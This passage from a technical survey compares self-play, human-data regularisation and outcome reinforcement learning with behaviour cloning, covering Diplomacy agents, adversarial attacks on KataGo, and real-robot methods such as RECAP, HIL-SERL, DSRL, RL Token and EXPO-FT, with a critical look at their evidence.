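This is a moderate form of the shortcut view. The final controller received no further help from the VLA model after the switch-off, but the VLA model had learned from demonstrations. The simulator also gave the controller exact object positions, which made practice easier than it would have been with camera images.

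### Conventions in Diplomacy and driving

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each commanding a European power, write their orders in secret and carry them out at the same time. An attack often succeeds only with another player's support, so players have to cooperate with people they may later betray. Most of the research described here used the version without messages, where players can signal only through their moves.

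In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player variant. In the full game, it learned a way of playing that was incompatible with agents built on human data.

The number of players explains the difference. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes each side equally often at least breaks even on average against any opponent. With seven players there is no such guarantee, and there may be several equilibria whose strategies don't work together. For example, agents that learn to drive by self-play on an empty island may all settle on driving on the left. They will never crash into each other, but they won't learn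 that people elsewhere drive on the right.

Human data can supply the missing convention. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called piKL in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. It chooses actions with probability

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $\tau$ is a policy cloned from human games, $Q(a)$ is the estimated value of the action, and $\lambda$ sets how closely to follow people. This is the best policy under a KL penalty towards the clone, with $\lambda$ in the role that $\beta$ had earlier.

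*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, an agent that learns through self-play to respond well to simulated players who stay fairly close to human habits. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus scored higher on average than every other participant who played more than two games. Besides giving the agent a starting point, the model trained to imitate humans provided information about which of many workable conventions its opponents would follow, which more self-play couldn't have supplied.

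Driving among people also depends on conventions, but self-play has worked well there without human data. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) trained a driving policy in Gigaflow, a simulator that produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on one eight-GPU machine. After 1.6 billion kilometres of practice, the policy outperformed earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, which included recorded real traffic, and averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents.

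A likely reason for the difference from Diplomacy is that people had already written down the most important driving conventions. Road maps show which way each lane runs, and the reward can penalise a policy for ignoring lanes or traffic lights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also varied the vehicles and driving styles in training, which should make a policy less dependent on others driving exactly as it does. All these tests were in simulation, so they don't show how well the policy would handle a driver who waves it through or edges forward at a junction.

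### Gaps in superhuman play

Even in Go, which doesn't require cooperating with a partner, self-play training can leave large weaknesses. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned through self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of games when KataGo used enough search to play at a superhuman level.

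The attacker doesn't play Go well in general. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges the ring as safe until it's too late to save it. People can learn the trick. Without a computer's help, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. The same approach worked against other superhuman Go programs.

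Like a clone, a self-play agent has gaps in its data, because it sees few positions that neither copy of it tries to reach. AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn ladders, which may be related, because ladders and rings both require a program to follow connected stones over long distances. Training on ordinary human games wouldn't necessarily fill the gap with rings, since large ones are rare in those games too.

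KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new forms of the ring attack. So the weakness extends beyond a few missing positions. OpenAI Five's 42 losses to public teams are much weaker evidence of the same kind, because those teams had only four days to look for flaws.

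### When demonstrations are dispensable

Berner and colleagues suggest that their method can solve any zero-sum contest between two teams if hundreds of thousands of copies of the contest can be simulated. The other cases indicate how much each of these requirements matters.

A fast simulator matters most when early success is rare. If a random policy succeeds once in a million attempts, it will take about an hour to succeed in a simulator that runs a million attempts an hour, but almost two years on a physical robot that makes one attempt a minute. Demonstrations are therefore much more useful for training the robot, even if the two tasks are otherwise the same.

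However, a fast simulator can't make up for a reward that the agent almost never reaches. If one attempt in $10^{18}$ succeeds, the same simulator would need over 100 million years to produce a success. People then have to make the reward easier to reach by rewarding intermediate steps, simplifying the controls or providing demonstrations. All three use human knowledge, so an agent trained without demonstrations may still depend on people knowing, for example, that wood has to be collected before iron.

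Zero-sum play isn't strictly necessary, since DreamerV3 had no opponent and most drivers aren't trying to make each other lose. But it lets the agent reach the reward without anyone designing intermediate steps, because one side wins every decisive game and the opponent gets harder to beat as the agent improves. When there are two sides, an agent that is strong against copies of itself is usually strong against other opponents too, apart from weaknesses like KataGo's.

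Practice can't teach an agent to suit human partners unless people take part or someone writes their conventions into the task. Human games saved AlphaGo some exploration in Go, which AlphaGo Zero could do for itself, but in Diplomacy they contained facts about people that self-play would not have revealed. A robot that hands tools to a person or shares a narrow kitchen is closer to the Diplomacy case, and it usually also lacks a fast and accurate simulator.

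## Real robots that improve on their demonstrators

A physical robot can't practise faster than real time, and it has no game rules to determine whether it has succeeded. But since 2024, several groups have trained real robot arms with outcome reinforcement learning in hours or days. The trained robots nearly always succeeded more often than policies cloned from human data, and they usually worked faster. There is much less evidence that any robot outperformed its human demonstrators, because most experiments compared the robot's speed only with that of the cloned policy.

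### What makes practice hard on a physical robot

AlphaGo's policy played 1.28 million games in one day of outcome training. A robot working without breaks, at five minutes per attempt, would need about 12 years to make that many attempts. Lecturers at Stanford (2026) criticized one group of reinforcement learning methods for VLA models for needing a massive number of rollouts. They also said that many papers don't report how many rollouts they used, and that the results come only from simulation.

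Between a robot's attempts, someone usually has to put the objects back, and someone has to decide whether the attempt succeeded. That decision can require judgement, such as whether a shirt is neatly folded. An automatic detector that labels some failures as successes will reward the policy for those failures.

Trying out new movements can also damage the hardware. *KinetIQ Ascend* (June 2026), an account by Humanoid, which builds robots for factories and warehouses, describes a reflex that limits the damage. When the force at the wrist gets too high, the robot stops and quickly retraces its last movements.

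A robot's surroundings also change during training. In one of Humanoid's runs, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but training had not improved the policy. The company was also using the original, untrained policy in about 10% of attempts, and its reward rose just as much. A simple before-and-after comparison would have wrongly attributed the increase to training.

Many current VLA models generate actions by flow matching, which makes REINFORCE and PPO hard to apply because both need the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. A Go policy outputs these probabilities, but a flow-matching model does not. It starts with a vector of random noise, which a network changes in several small steps until it becomes an action. Different noise can lead to different actions, so a single model can imitate both people who reach around a cup on the left and people who reach around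 it on the right.

Computing the probability of an action generated this way is much harder than generating it. Suppose, in one dimension, that the network turns noise values between 0 and 1 into movements between 0 and 2 millimetres. This stretches the range to twice its length, which halves the probability density. For a real model, the calculation has to track stretching in every direction at every step. The VLA model π0 outputs a chunk of 50 future movements with 32 numbers each, or 1,600 numbers in all.

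Humanoid solves this by adding a little randomness to one of the generation steps. The outcome of that step then follows a bell curve, so its density is easy to compute and PPO can use it. Physical Intelligence's method, RECAP, doesn't need action probabilities.

### How RECAP learns from good and bad attempts

Amin and colleagues used RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies") to train π\*0.6, a VLA model that makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles boxes. The method turns outcome training into a kind of cloning. The model learns to copy all the recorded actions, each with a short text label marking it as good or bad. When the robot works, it always receives the label for good actions.

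Training starts from a reward that is the same for every task:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large penalty. A quick success therefore scores best, a slow success scores worse, and a failure scores worst. A person decides whether each attempt succeeded.

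A value function then learns to predict the total remaining reward from the camera images. If the attempt is going to succeed, this total is minus the number of steps left. The network assigns a probability to each of 201 bins, and the value is the probability-weighted average of the bins. Amin and colleagues divide the values by the task's maximum length so that they fall between −1 and 0. On a task with a ten-minute limit, evenly spaced bins would be three seconds apart.

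The advantage of a stretch of $N$ steps is the reward collected along the way plus the change in value:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. For example, a robot may grasp an espresso machine's portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at a bad angle and only later struggle to insert it. To keep the numbers small, count one step per second (the real robot takes 50). Before the grasp, the value function predicts 100 more steps, so $V = -100$. The grasp takes 10 steps. If the angle is bad, the prediction afterwards is 130 more steps, and the advantage is

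$$-10 + (-130) - (-100) = -40.$$

If the angle is good and the prediction falls to 80 more steps, the advantage is $-10 - 80 + 100 = +10$. With a threshold of zero, the bad grasp gets the text label "Advantage: negative" in the training data, and the good one gets "Advantage: positive". The negative label identifies the grasp as the mistake, even though the trouble appears only during insertion.

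The model then trains on both grasps with its ordinary cloning loss. Bayes' rule gives the effect of asking for a positive action afterwards. Suppose the robot used the good angle in 40% of its attempts, and that 90% of good grasps and 20% of bad ones received the positive label (the value function makes errors). Among the positive examples, the share of good grasps is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = 75\%.$$

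A model that has learned the labelled data perfectly therefore uses the good angle 75% of the time. If the robot then collects an equal amount of new data with this policy, and the labels are just as accurate, training on both batches raises that share to about 86%.

In this example, RECAP only makes an existing action more common. New actions have to come from randomness in the policy or from people, who sometimes take over the robot to correct it. Amin and colleagues label all of these corrections positive, whatever the value function predicts, though they acknowledge that an operator's correction isn't always the best action.

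The full procedure begins with pretraining on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks, labelled in this way. The model then learns one task through ordinary supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that all carry the positive label. It then practises that task in one or more rounds. Each round adds new attempts to the data and retrains the value function and the policy, starting from their pretrained versions rather than the previous round's. Amin and colleagues found this useful for preventing drift.

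### What RECAP gained

Practice more than doubled throughput (successes per hour) on the espresso and varied laundry tasks and cut failures roughly in half, compared with the same model after supervised fine-tuning. The gain therefore comes from what the robots did and the corrections they received after fine-tuning. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

The paper reports practice in attempts rather than hours. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without any human corrections. Throughput rose by 50% overall. The first round raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robots faster.

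In the box task, each round had 600 attempts without help and 360 in which a person could step in. At five minutes each, that is 80 robot-hours. Throughput fell after the first round and then doubled in the second. The final policy folded and labelled a box within the ten-minute limit about 90% of the time. Most failures were timeouts, so part of the gain in reliability came from working faster.

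Amin and colleagues announced in November 2025 that the success rate on making espresso had more than doubled. If it had doubled to 90%, failures would have fallen from 55% to 10%, more than a fivefold drop. The 2026 paper reports that failures halved, which is the safer figure.

Amin and colleagues also tested whether practice could remove one fault. They laid a T-shirt flat in a way that often led the fine-tuned policy to fold it wrongly, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

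They also compared RECAP with two other ways of learning from the same T-shirt data. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) clones every action but gives it a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage. At one plausible setting, the good grasp in the example would count 12 times as much as the bad one. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but made the robot slow. The other method, a version of PPO, also fell far short of RECAP's throughput. Neither improved much on the fine-tuned policy.

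The AWR result supports the decision to keep the bad actions and label them. The PPO result is harder to interpret because PPO is designed for fresh rollouts by the current policy, and this data came from demonstrators and several earlier policies. Amin and colleagues had to keep PPO's updates very small to make training stable. The experiment shows that RECAP makes better use of old data than PPO does, but not that PPO would do worse if trained on fresh rollouts.

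### HIL-SERL and an hour or two of practice

An earlier system had already beaten cloning with much less practice. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, which trains a small network for a single task. The learner keeps 20 to 30 demonstrations in memory and draws half of each training batch from this human data and half from the robot's own practice, rather than starting from a clone.

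A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward that will follow an action, and the policy shifts towards actions for which the critic predicts high reward. The reward comes from an image classifier that recognises a finished task. A person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck, often at first and eventually not at all. The critic can learn from anyone's actions, so it also learns from these interventions.

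For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained clones with HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which a person decides when to take over and the policy copies the corrections. On most tasks, the clones had as many demonstrations and attempts as HIL-SERL, and about as many interventions. The clones averaged a 49.7% success rate and 9.6 seconds per task, compared with 100% and 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL.

HIL-SERL trained for 1 to 2.5 hours on most tasks. It learned to insert a memory card in 1.5 hours and succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 29% for the behavior-cloned policy. Learning to fit a timing belt with two arms took 6 hours, and the cloned policy succeeded at that task only 2% of the time.

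Discounting rewarded the policy more for finishing sooner, but the time it took to flip an object in a pan fell only from 3.9 to 3.8 seconds, perhaps because gravity largely determines how long a flip takes.

A robot that succeeds in all 100 of its trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%. Luo and colleagues describe the speeds as "super-human", but their results table gives times only for the clones, not for the people who controlled the robot.

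Luo and colleagues tested HIL-SERL on three tasks without any demonstrations or interventions, and it never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no interventions, its success rate was 100% on flipping, 48% on the memory card task and 0% on a car dashboard task.

### Adding a small network to a large model

Each HIL-SERL network can perform only one task and lacks the broad skills of a VLA model. RECAP keeps those skills, but each round of retraining takes about 200 hours on a high-end GPU. Several groups have therefore left the large model unchanged or nearly unchanged and trained a small network to improve its actions.

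The simplest version is a residual policy, which adds a correction to each of the large model's actions. If the model outputs a move of 10 millimetres to the left, the residual policy might add another 2. This works only when the model's action is already close to right. Luo and colleagues tested a residual method on top of clones trained from 200 demonstrations. It raised the success rate from 46% to 97% on the flipping task, but lowered it from 12% to 0% on the memory card task and from 35% to 0% on the dashboard task.

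Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, change a flow-matching model's input noise instead of its output. Once the noise is drawn, the rest of the process is fixed, so their method, DSRL, trains a small policy to choose the noise. Suppose the noise is a single number from a standard bell curve, and the model slides an object when the number is below 0.5 and lifts it otherwise. With randomly drawn noise, it lifts 31% of the time. If lifting succeeds and sliding fails, the small policy only has to learn to supply a number such as 1.

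This avoids the problem of action probabilities, because the small policy outputs noise and can have simple probabilities of its own. The method also doesn't need access to the large model's weights, but it can produce only actions that the large model would generate from some noise. Wagenmaker and colleagues find that the method works as long as the original policy sometimes solves the task.

A clone trained on 10 demonstrations put a cube in a bowl in 2 of 10 trials, and in 9 of 10 after about 40 practice attempts with DSRL. With the large model π0, success at switching on a toaster rose from 5 of 20 trials to 18 of 20 after 80 attempts. Placing a spoon on a plate improved from 15 of 20 to 19 of 20 after 65 attempts, but with so few trials, an improvement at least that large would occur about 9% of the time even if practice had no effect.

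Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, give the small network more freedom. They compress the VLA model's internal activity into one short vector, the RL token, which tells the small network what the large one has perceived. The small network also receives the large model's proposed movements $\tilde a$ and outputs its own movements $a$. Training minimises

$$-Q(x,a) + \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde a\rVert^2$$

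where $Q$ is the critic's prediction of reward, $x$ is what the small network observes, and $\beta$ sets how strongly to stay near the proposal. Suppose the model proposes moving 10 millimetres and the critic's rating falls with the square of the distance from 14. At $\beta = 1$ the best compromise is 12 millimetres, and at $\beta = 0.25$ it is 13.2. The penalty does the same job as AlphaStar's KL penalty, and removing it hurt more than removing any other component.

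Xu and colleagues apply the small network only to the hardest few seconds of a task, such as lining up a screwdriver with a screw. During training, a person chooses when to hand over control and judges the result. The large model first learned each task from 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations. The robot then collected 15 minutes to 5 hours of practice data per task. Success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. The large model could already plug in an Ethernet cable reliably, so the main gain on that task was speed.

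*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. A VLA model generates eight sequences of movements, and a small network adds a limited correction to each. The robot then uses whichever of the 16 original and corrected sequences the critic rates highest. People can intervene, as in HIL-SERL.

However, EXPO-FT keeps training the large model on the growing data with the model's ordinary cloning loss, so it can gradually learn the improved actions. When Dong and colleagues froze the large model, the system no longer reached a perfect score within the same amount of practice.

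Across eight tasks, including flipping a toy egg and potting a pool ball, the fine-tuned clone averaged 20.5 successes in 30 trials. After an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data, EXPO-FT succeeded in all 30 trials of every task. HG-DAgger averaged 22.1 successes, and on the pool shot it reduced successes from 23 to 14. Succeeding in 30 of 30 trials is consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%, so these results don't show that EXPO-FT is as reliable as HIL-SERL was over 100 trials.

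In follow-up tests on one or two of the tasks, EXPO-FT still succeeded 30 out of 30 times without human interventions, but it needed more practice. It did so even when the large model started from random weights. Pretraining therefore mainly reduced the practice needed here, though the system probably still had the task's demonstrations in its memory.

### Humanoid's results in industrial tasks

Humanoid claims similar gains from PPO on a two-armed robot, but with days of practice per task instead of minutes or hours. Success at lifting warehouse totes rose from 77.6% to 98.9% after about four days, and success at handing over water bottles rose from 80% to 98% in about three days. In a third task, moving steel rings from a bin to a conveyor, five days of practice raised throughput from 291 to 412 rings per hour, but the share of successful grasps rose only from 60% to 67%.

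Part of the extra speed came from raising the playback rate in stages. The model outputs a series of target positions, and the robot can play them back faster than people recorded them. A sudden increase makes the arm pull away before the gripper has closed, so Humanoid raised the rate from 60 to 75 and then 90 positions per second, and let the policy practise at each speed. In one run, the average reward fell from about 0.8 to 0.4 at the first increase and then recovered. Raising the rate helps with exploration because small random variations in a slow movement would rarely add up to a fast one.

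The company also reports that practice on bottles alone raised the robot's throughput by 40% on snack cans and by 13% on small soft bags. The starting policy had already learned from demonstrations with all three objects, so practice improved the robot's existing skills rather than teaching it to handle new objects.

These are a company's figures for its own product, and the account doesn't give the number of trials. Still, comparing against a policy running at the same time is a better control than using a score from before training.

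Humanoid is aiming for 99.9% success and says it has "line of sight" to this goal. This is an extrapolation from progress on the real robot, which has so far followed the curve of a simulation that reached 100%. Going from 98.9% to 99.9% means eliminating ten of every eleven remaining failures, and demonstrating a 99.9% success rate with reasonable confidence would take about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure.

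### Better at what, and better than whom

Throughput combines reliability and speed, since it is the success rate multiplied by the number of attempts per hour. For Humanoid's totes, it rose from 122 to 279 per hour, a factor of about 2.3. Most of the gain was in speed, as the average attempt became 1.8 times as fast and the success rate rose by a factor of almost 1.3. RECAP's T-shirt result was also largely a gain in speed, because the robot was already reliable before it practised. EXPO-FT's reported gains are mainly in reliability, although its attempts also became shorter during training.

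| System and task | Practice | Success before and after | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL, average of all tasks | 1 to 2.5 hours for most | 49.7% (matched clone), 100% | 9.6 s for the clone, 5.4 s after practice |
| DSRL, toaster | 80 attempts | 25%, 90% | Not reported |
| RECAP, T-shirts and shorts | 600 attempts | Already high, above 90% | Throughput up 50% |
| RL Token, screw | Up to about 5 hours of data | 20%, 65% | Up to 3 times as fast across tasks |
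| EXPO-FT, average of 8 tasks | 19 minutes of data | 68%, 100% | Shorter attempts |
| KinetIQ Ascend, totes | About 4 days | 77.6%, 98.9% | 22.9 s before, 12.8 s after |

The practice times aren't directly comparable. HIL-SERL's hours include resets, pauses and computation, while RL Token's figures exclude resets and other overhead. In one RL Token experiment, 5 minutes of data on the hard part of the task took about 40 minutes to collect. EXPO-FT's 19 minutes are also roughly the time the robot spent moving. Part of the apparent progress from hours in 2024 to minutes in 2026 is therefore a change in what researchers count.

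Only RL Token provides a clear comparison with human operators. On the Ethernet task, half of the trained policy's insertion attempts were faster than every expert demonstration. The cloned model would approach the port, back off and try again, sometimes several times. The trained policy usually pushed the plug in with one smooth motion, and if it missed, it pressed and wiggled the plug until it went in. Xu and colleagues report that this wiggling does not appear in the demonstrations.

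Even this result compares the robot with people controlling a robot arm remotely, which is slower than doing a task such as plugging in a cable by hand. None of these comparisons shows that a robot outperforms a person working by hand, which is the standard that matters to a factory. Humanoid's robot played back its movements at 1.5 times the recorded rate, but the company gives no times for human workers on the same tasks.

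### What happened when other researchers tried these methods

Most of the independent evidence comes from researchers who reran an older method to compare it with their own. HIL-SERL did badly in these tests. When Dong and colleagues ran it on four tasks, it averaged 5.5 successes in 30 trials. With extra practice on two of the tasks, it reached 27 on picking up a cube and 13 on the pool shot. They attribute the difference from HIL-SERL's original results to the wider range of starting positions in their tests. *ReF-HIL* (2026) also uses HIL-SERL's public code as a baseline, on a different type of arm.

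HIL-SERL also failed to learn the Ethernet task for Xu and colleagues. They attribute the failure to their robot's control rate, which was five times as high as in the original HIL-SERL experiments, and to the lack of a boundary around the area it could explore. Charles Xu and Sergey Levine helped create HIL-SERL, so unfamiliarity with the method can't be the reason. A sparse reward is harder to learn from when each attempt contains five times as many decisions, so HIL-SERL's perfect scores probably depended on a carefully limited setup.

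DSRL had mixed results. In the Ethernet test it was about as reliable as RL Token but much slower. On the four tasks in Dong and colleagues' comparison, it averaged 19 successes in 30, compared with 18.8 for the clone it started from. They argue that DSRL could not go beyond behaviour the model already had. A weakness of all these reruns is that researchers have more reason to tune their own method than a competitor's.

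The newer methods have had less time for such tests. RLinf's *RL Token* is an open-source version of the method for inserting pegs, so other laboratories can now try it. The RECAP results come from Physical Intelligence's own robots, and people judged success by the company's criteria.

The studies are also less independent than their number suggests. Levine co-authored the papers on HIL-SERL, DSRL, RECAP and RL Token, and Chelsea Finn co-authored those on RECAP and EXPO-FT. Humanoid's team reported gains of similar size with different robots and a different algorithm. If its figures are accurate, they are better evidence that practice improves cloned robot policies in general than another success by the same researchers would be.

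## Does recovery come from outcomes or from better demonstrations?

Useful tests of recovery disturb the robot or start it from a failed state, because a higher success rate alone doesn't show that it has learned to recover. In such tests, outcome training does far better than cloning from clean demonstrations. But clean demonstrations contain almost no recoveries, and robots that copied demonstrated recoveries also learned to recover. The evidence so far suggests that a policy learns to recover when its training includes the states that follow mistakes and some signal of what works there, whether these come from its own practice or from a person.

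### Moving the object during the task

The most direct comparison comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained a simulated arm to pick up a named object and put it on a plate. They started from OpenVLA, an open-source VLA model, and trained one version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations of the task and another with PPO, using a reward of 1 for placing the object and 0.1 for grasping and holding it.

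The demonstrations came from a motion planner, a program that calculates a path for the arm. Liu and colleagues tried up to 64,000 of them, but success levelled off at about 16,000, so they used the policy trained on that number for the comparison. The SFT policy's weaknesses therefore don't come from having too few demonstrations of this kind.

Both versions trained with 16 objects, 16 table surfaces and varied positions, then faced changes they had not seen. On unseen objects and tables, PPO did 42.6% better. The full results separate the kinds of change:

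| Test | SFT success | PPO success | Share of normal success kept (SFT, PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78% | 94% | |
| Unseen table | 72% | 84% | 92%, 90% |
| Strong image noise | 51% | 67% | 65%, 71% |
| Unseen object | 45% | 71% | 58%, 76% |
| New object and plate positions | 57% | 81% | 73%, 86% |
| New starting pose for the arm | 34% | 80% | 43%, 85% |
| Object moved during the episode | 29% | 75% | 37%, 79% |

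Liu and colleagues conclude that PPO and SFT are equally robust to visual changes. PPO succeeded more often in every visual test, but it also succeeded more often under training conditions, and both policies lost similar shares of their normal success. The researchers suggest that neither method teaches a policy to cope with more visual variety than training includes. The two methods differ much more when the arm has to move in an unfamiliar way.

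The last row is the closest to a test of recovery. At the fifth step of the episode, the simulator moved the object elsewhere on the table. In the rollouts that Liu and colleagues illustrate, the PPO policy followed moved objects and retried failed grasps, while the SFT policy carried on despite being in the wrong place. In another rollout, the SFT policy kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding. They don't report how often each behaviour occurred.

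The SFT policy partly adjusted to the move, still grasping the object in 57% of these episodes. But it finished the task in only half of the episodes where it grasped the object, compared with about 85% under training conditions. The PPO policy grasped the object in 89% of episodes and finished the task in 84% of those. The SFT policy therefore did worse both at grasping the object and at finishing the task afterwards.

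A likely reason is that the demonstrations contained no failed grasps or moved objects. The SFT policy's movements clustered around the planner's paths, while movements during PPO training covered more of the workspace and more gripper angles. The experiment therefore shows that cloning didn't produce recovery from demonstrations without recoveries, but leaves open whether it could do so from demonstrations that include them.

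Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, reran the experiment and got a better clone from less data. They used 2,000 demonstrations and stopped training early. This clone almost matched PPO under visual changes (74% success against 76%) but fell far behind under changes to positions and movements (46% against 82%). Better tuning of the cloning stage can therefore explain little of PPO's advantage in the tests closest to recovery.

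Poyarkov and colleagues also found that a policy that imitates the demonstrations better can be a worse starting point for learning these skills. After a million steps of PPO training, the agent that started from the SFT policy succeeded in 51% of the position and movement tests. The agent that started from a model briefly warmed up on 140 demonstrations, as described earlier, succeeded in 67%, although it did worse in the other tests. They suggest that fitting the demonstrations closely made the policy's movements harder to change later.

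Temporarily penalizing departures from the SFT policy worked better than starting from it. Poyarkov and colleagues began with the warmed-up model, added a KL penalty for departing from the SFT policy, and phased it out over the first 300,000 steps. This method reached 79% in the same tests after a million steps, close to plain PPO's result after two million. They trained each method at most twice, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

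### When copying is enough in theory

Ross and colleagues introduced Dataset Aggregation (DAgger) as a remedy for compounding error. In each round, the current policy acts, an expert labels the states it reached with the actions the expert would have taken, and the policy retrains on all the data collected so far. If the policy drifts off course, it learns how to recover from the expert's labels for those states.

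This keeps errors rare on the states the policy itself visits, which the linear bound $ueT$ assumes. If one wrong action adds at most $u = 5$ steps, an error rate of $e = 0.01$ over $T = 100$ steps adds at most 5 steps in total, compared with 100 under the quadratic bound for plain cloning. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and expert labels on those states then give no better guarantee than plain cloning.

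Like reinforcement learning, DAgger collects data from the learner's own behaviour. Ross and colleagues suggested that a similar method could use estimates of future cost, which a value function provides, and might help explain why reinforcement learning works.

Plain cloning can also avoid the quadratic penalty in some cases, a question that Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, take up. The basic reasoning is short. Let $d$ be the probability that the clone departs from the expert at any point in an episode. If it never departs, it costs nothing extra, and if it does, the extra cost is at most $T$. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

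$$dT.$$

This grows linearly with the episode length $T$ if $d$ is fixed. If every step carries its own risk of a mistake, $d$ also grows with $T$, so the growth becomes quadratic. A clone that has learned the expert's rule exactly has no such risk, so it does well over episodes of any length without needing to be able to recover from mistakes.

A robot's movements are continuous, so they always differ slightly from the demonstrator's, and its performance depends on whether these differences shrink or grow. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die away on their own. For example, an error of 0.1 millimetres that grows by 10% per step reaches about 12 millimetres after 50 steps.

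The theorem applies when the expert and the imitator are smooth and deterministic, meaning that similar situations always lead to similar actions. It covers any method that learns only from the expert's data, including offline reinforcement learning. In these cases, adding rewards to clean demonstrations doesn't solve the problem, because the demonstrations still don't show what happens after the learner's own errors.

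An imitator can avoid the exponential result if it uses its recent history, chooses its actions partly at random, or reacts abruptly to small changes, or if the expert's data covers a wide enough range of states. Simchowitz and colleagues use the exceptions involving the imitator to explain why robots benefit from Diffusion Policy and from action chunking, in which a policy commits to a short sequence of movements. Many current VLA models output chunks and generate them from random noise, so the exponential result doesn't directly apply to them.

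### Teaching a robot to back up

In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can demonstrate recovery directly. They first looked for recoveries in a 1% sample of DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, and found them in only 3.68% of episodes.

Hu and colleagues distinguish recovery from correction. In a correction, a person takes over after a mistake and pushes the task forward from there. In a recovery, the person moves the robot back to a situation it already knows, even if this undoes some progress. (Elsewhere, this report uses "recovery" for both.) When a robot misses a shirt collar with a hanger, for example, the operator first pulls the hanger back to where the robot usually starts the insertion, then inserts it.

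RaC starts with a cloned policy. Every operator intervention must contain a recovery followed by a correction, and the episode ends once the intervention is over. Ending the episode there saves time, because a robot that continued after human help would reach later stages in positions it wouldn't normally get into by itself. RaC then retrains the policy on the combined data with the ordinary cloning loss and repeats the cycle.

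The method relies on backing up being easier than doing the task. A hanger can be in many places before an insertion but only a few after a successful one, so a robot needs less precision to retreat than to insert. Suppose that each attempt works half the time and that the robot can back up after 80% of its failures. A single attempt succeeds 50% of the time, but with up to two retries the robot succeeds

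$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 + (0.5 \times 0.8)^2 \times 0.5 = 78\%$$

of the time. The robot becomes more reliable even though its insertions are no better than before.

After training on five hours of data, RaC succeeded in 78.3% of 60 attempts to hang a shirt. Hu and colleagues compare this with 75% for an earlier system trained on about 89 hours of demonstrations. The two systems used different robots in different laboratories, so the comparison is only a rough guide to efficiency. On Hu and colleagues' own robot, RaC needed at most half as much data as training on ordinary demonstrations. It also beat HG-DAgger, in which operators gave mostly corrections and few recoveries.

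The RaC policies seem to back up and try again. In a simulated assembly task, their successful rollouts took longer than those of the other policies, which is consistent with retrying. Across training rounds, success also rose with the average number of recoveries in successful rollouts. This correlation is weaker evidence, because later policies had more training data of every kind and might have improved for other reasons.

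RaC is often a good example for the data view, but it also makes some use of outcomes. When the robot completed a whole task unaided, Hu and colleagues added that rollout to the training data and didn't count it against the human budget. This is a simple form of outcome training, and their results don't show how much these rollouts contributed.

### Using corrections and outcomes together

RECAP trains robots on both human corrections and practice, for different purposes. Amin and colleagues say that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and help the robot find solutions it wouldn't discover alone. They don't expect corrections to fix everything, because taking over a moving robot is disruptive, operators vary in quality, and a person can't easily improve something as subtle as overall speed.

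RECAP's laundry results support part of this division. Practice without any corrections made folding faster and stopped the robot from leaving a shirt's collar facing down, so a reward was enough to correct a recurring mistake. But the original policy failed "often" rather than always, which gave the robot some successes to learn from. Because the box task mixed corrections with unaided attempts, we can't tell how much each contributed to its gain.

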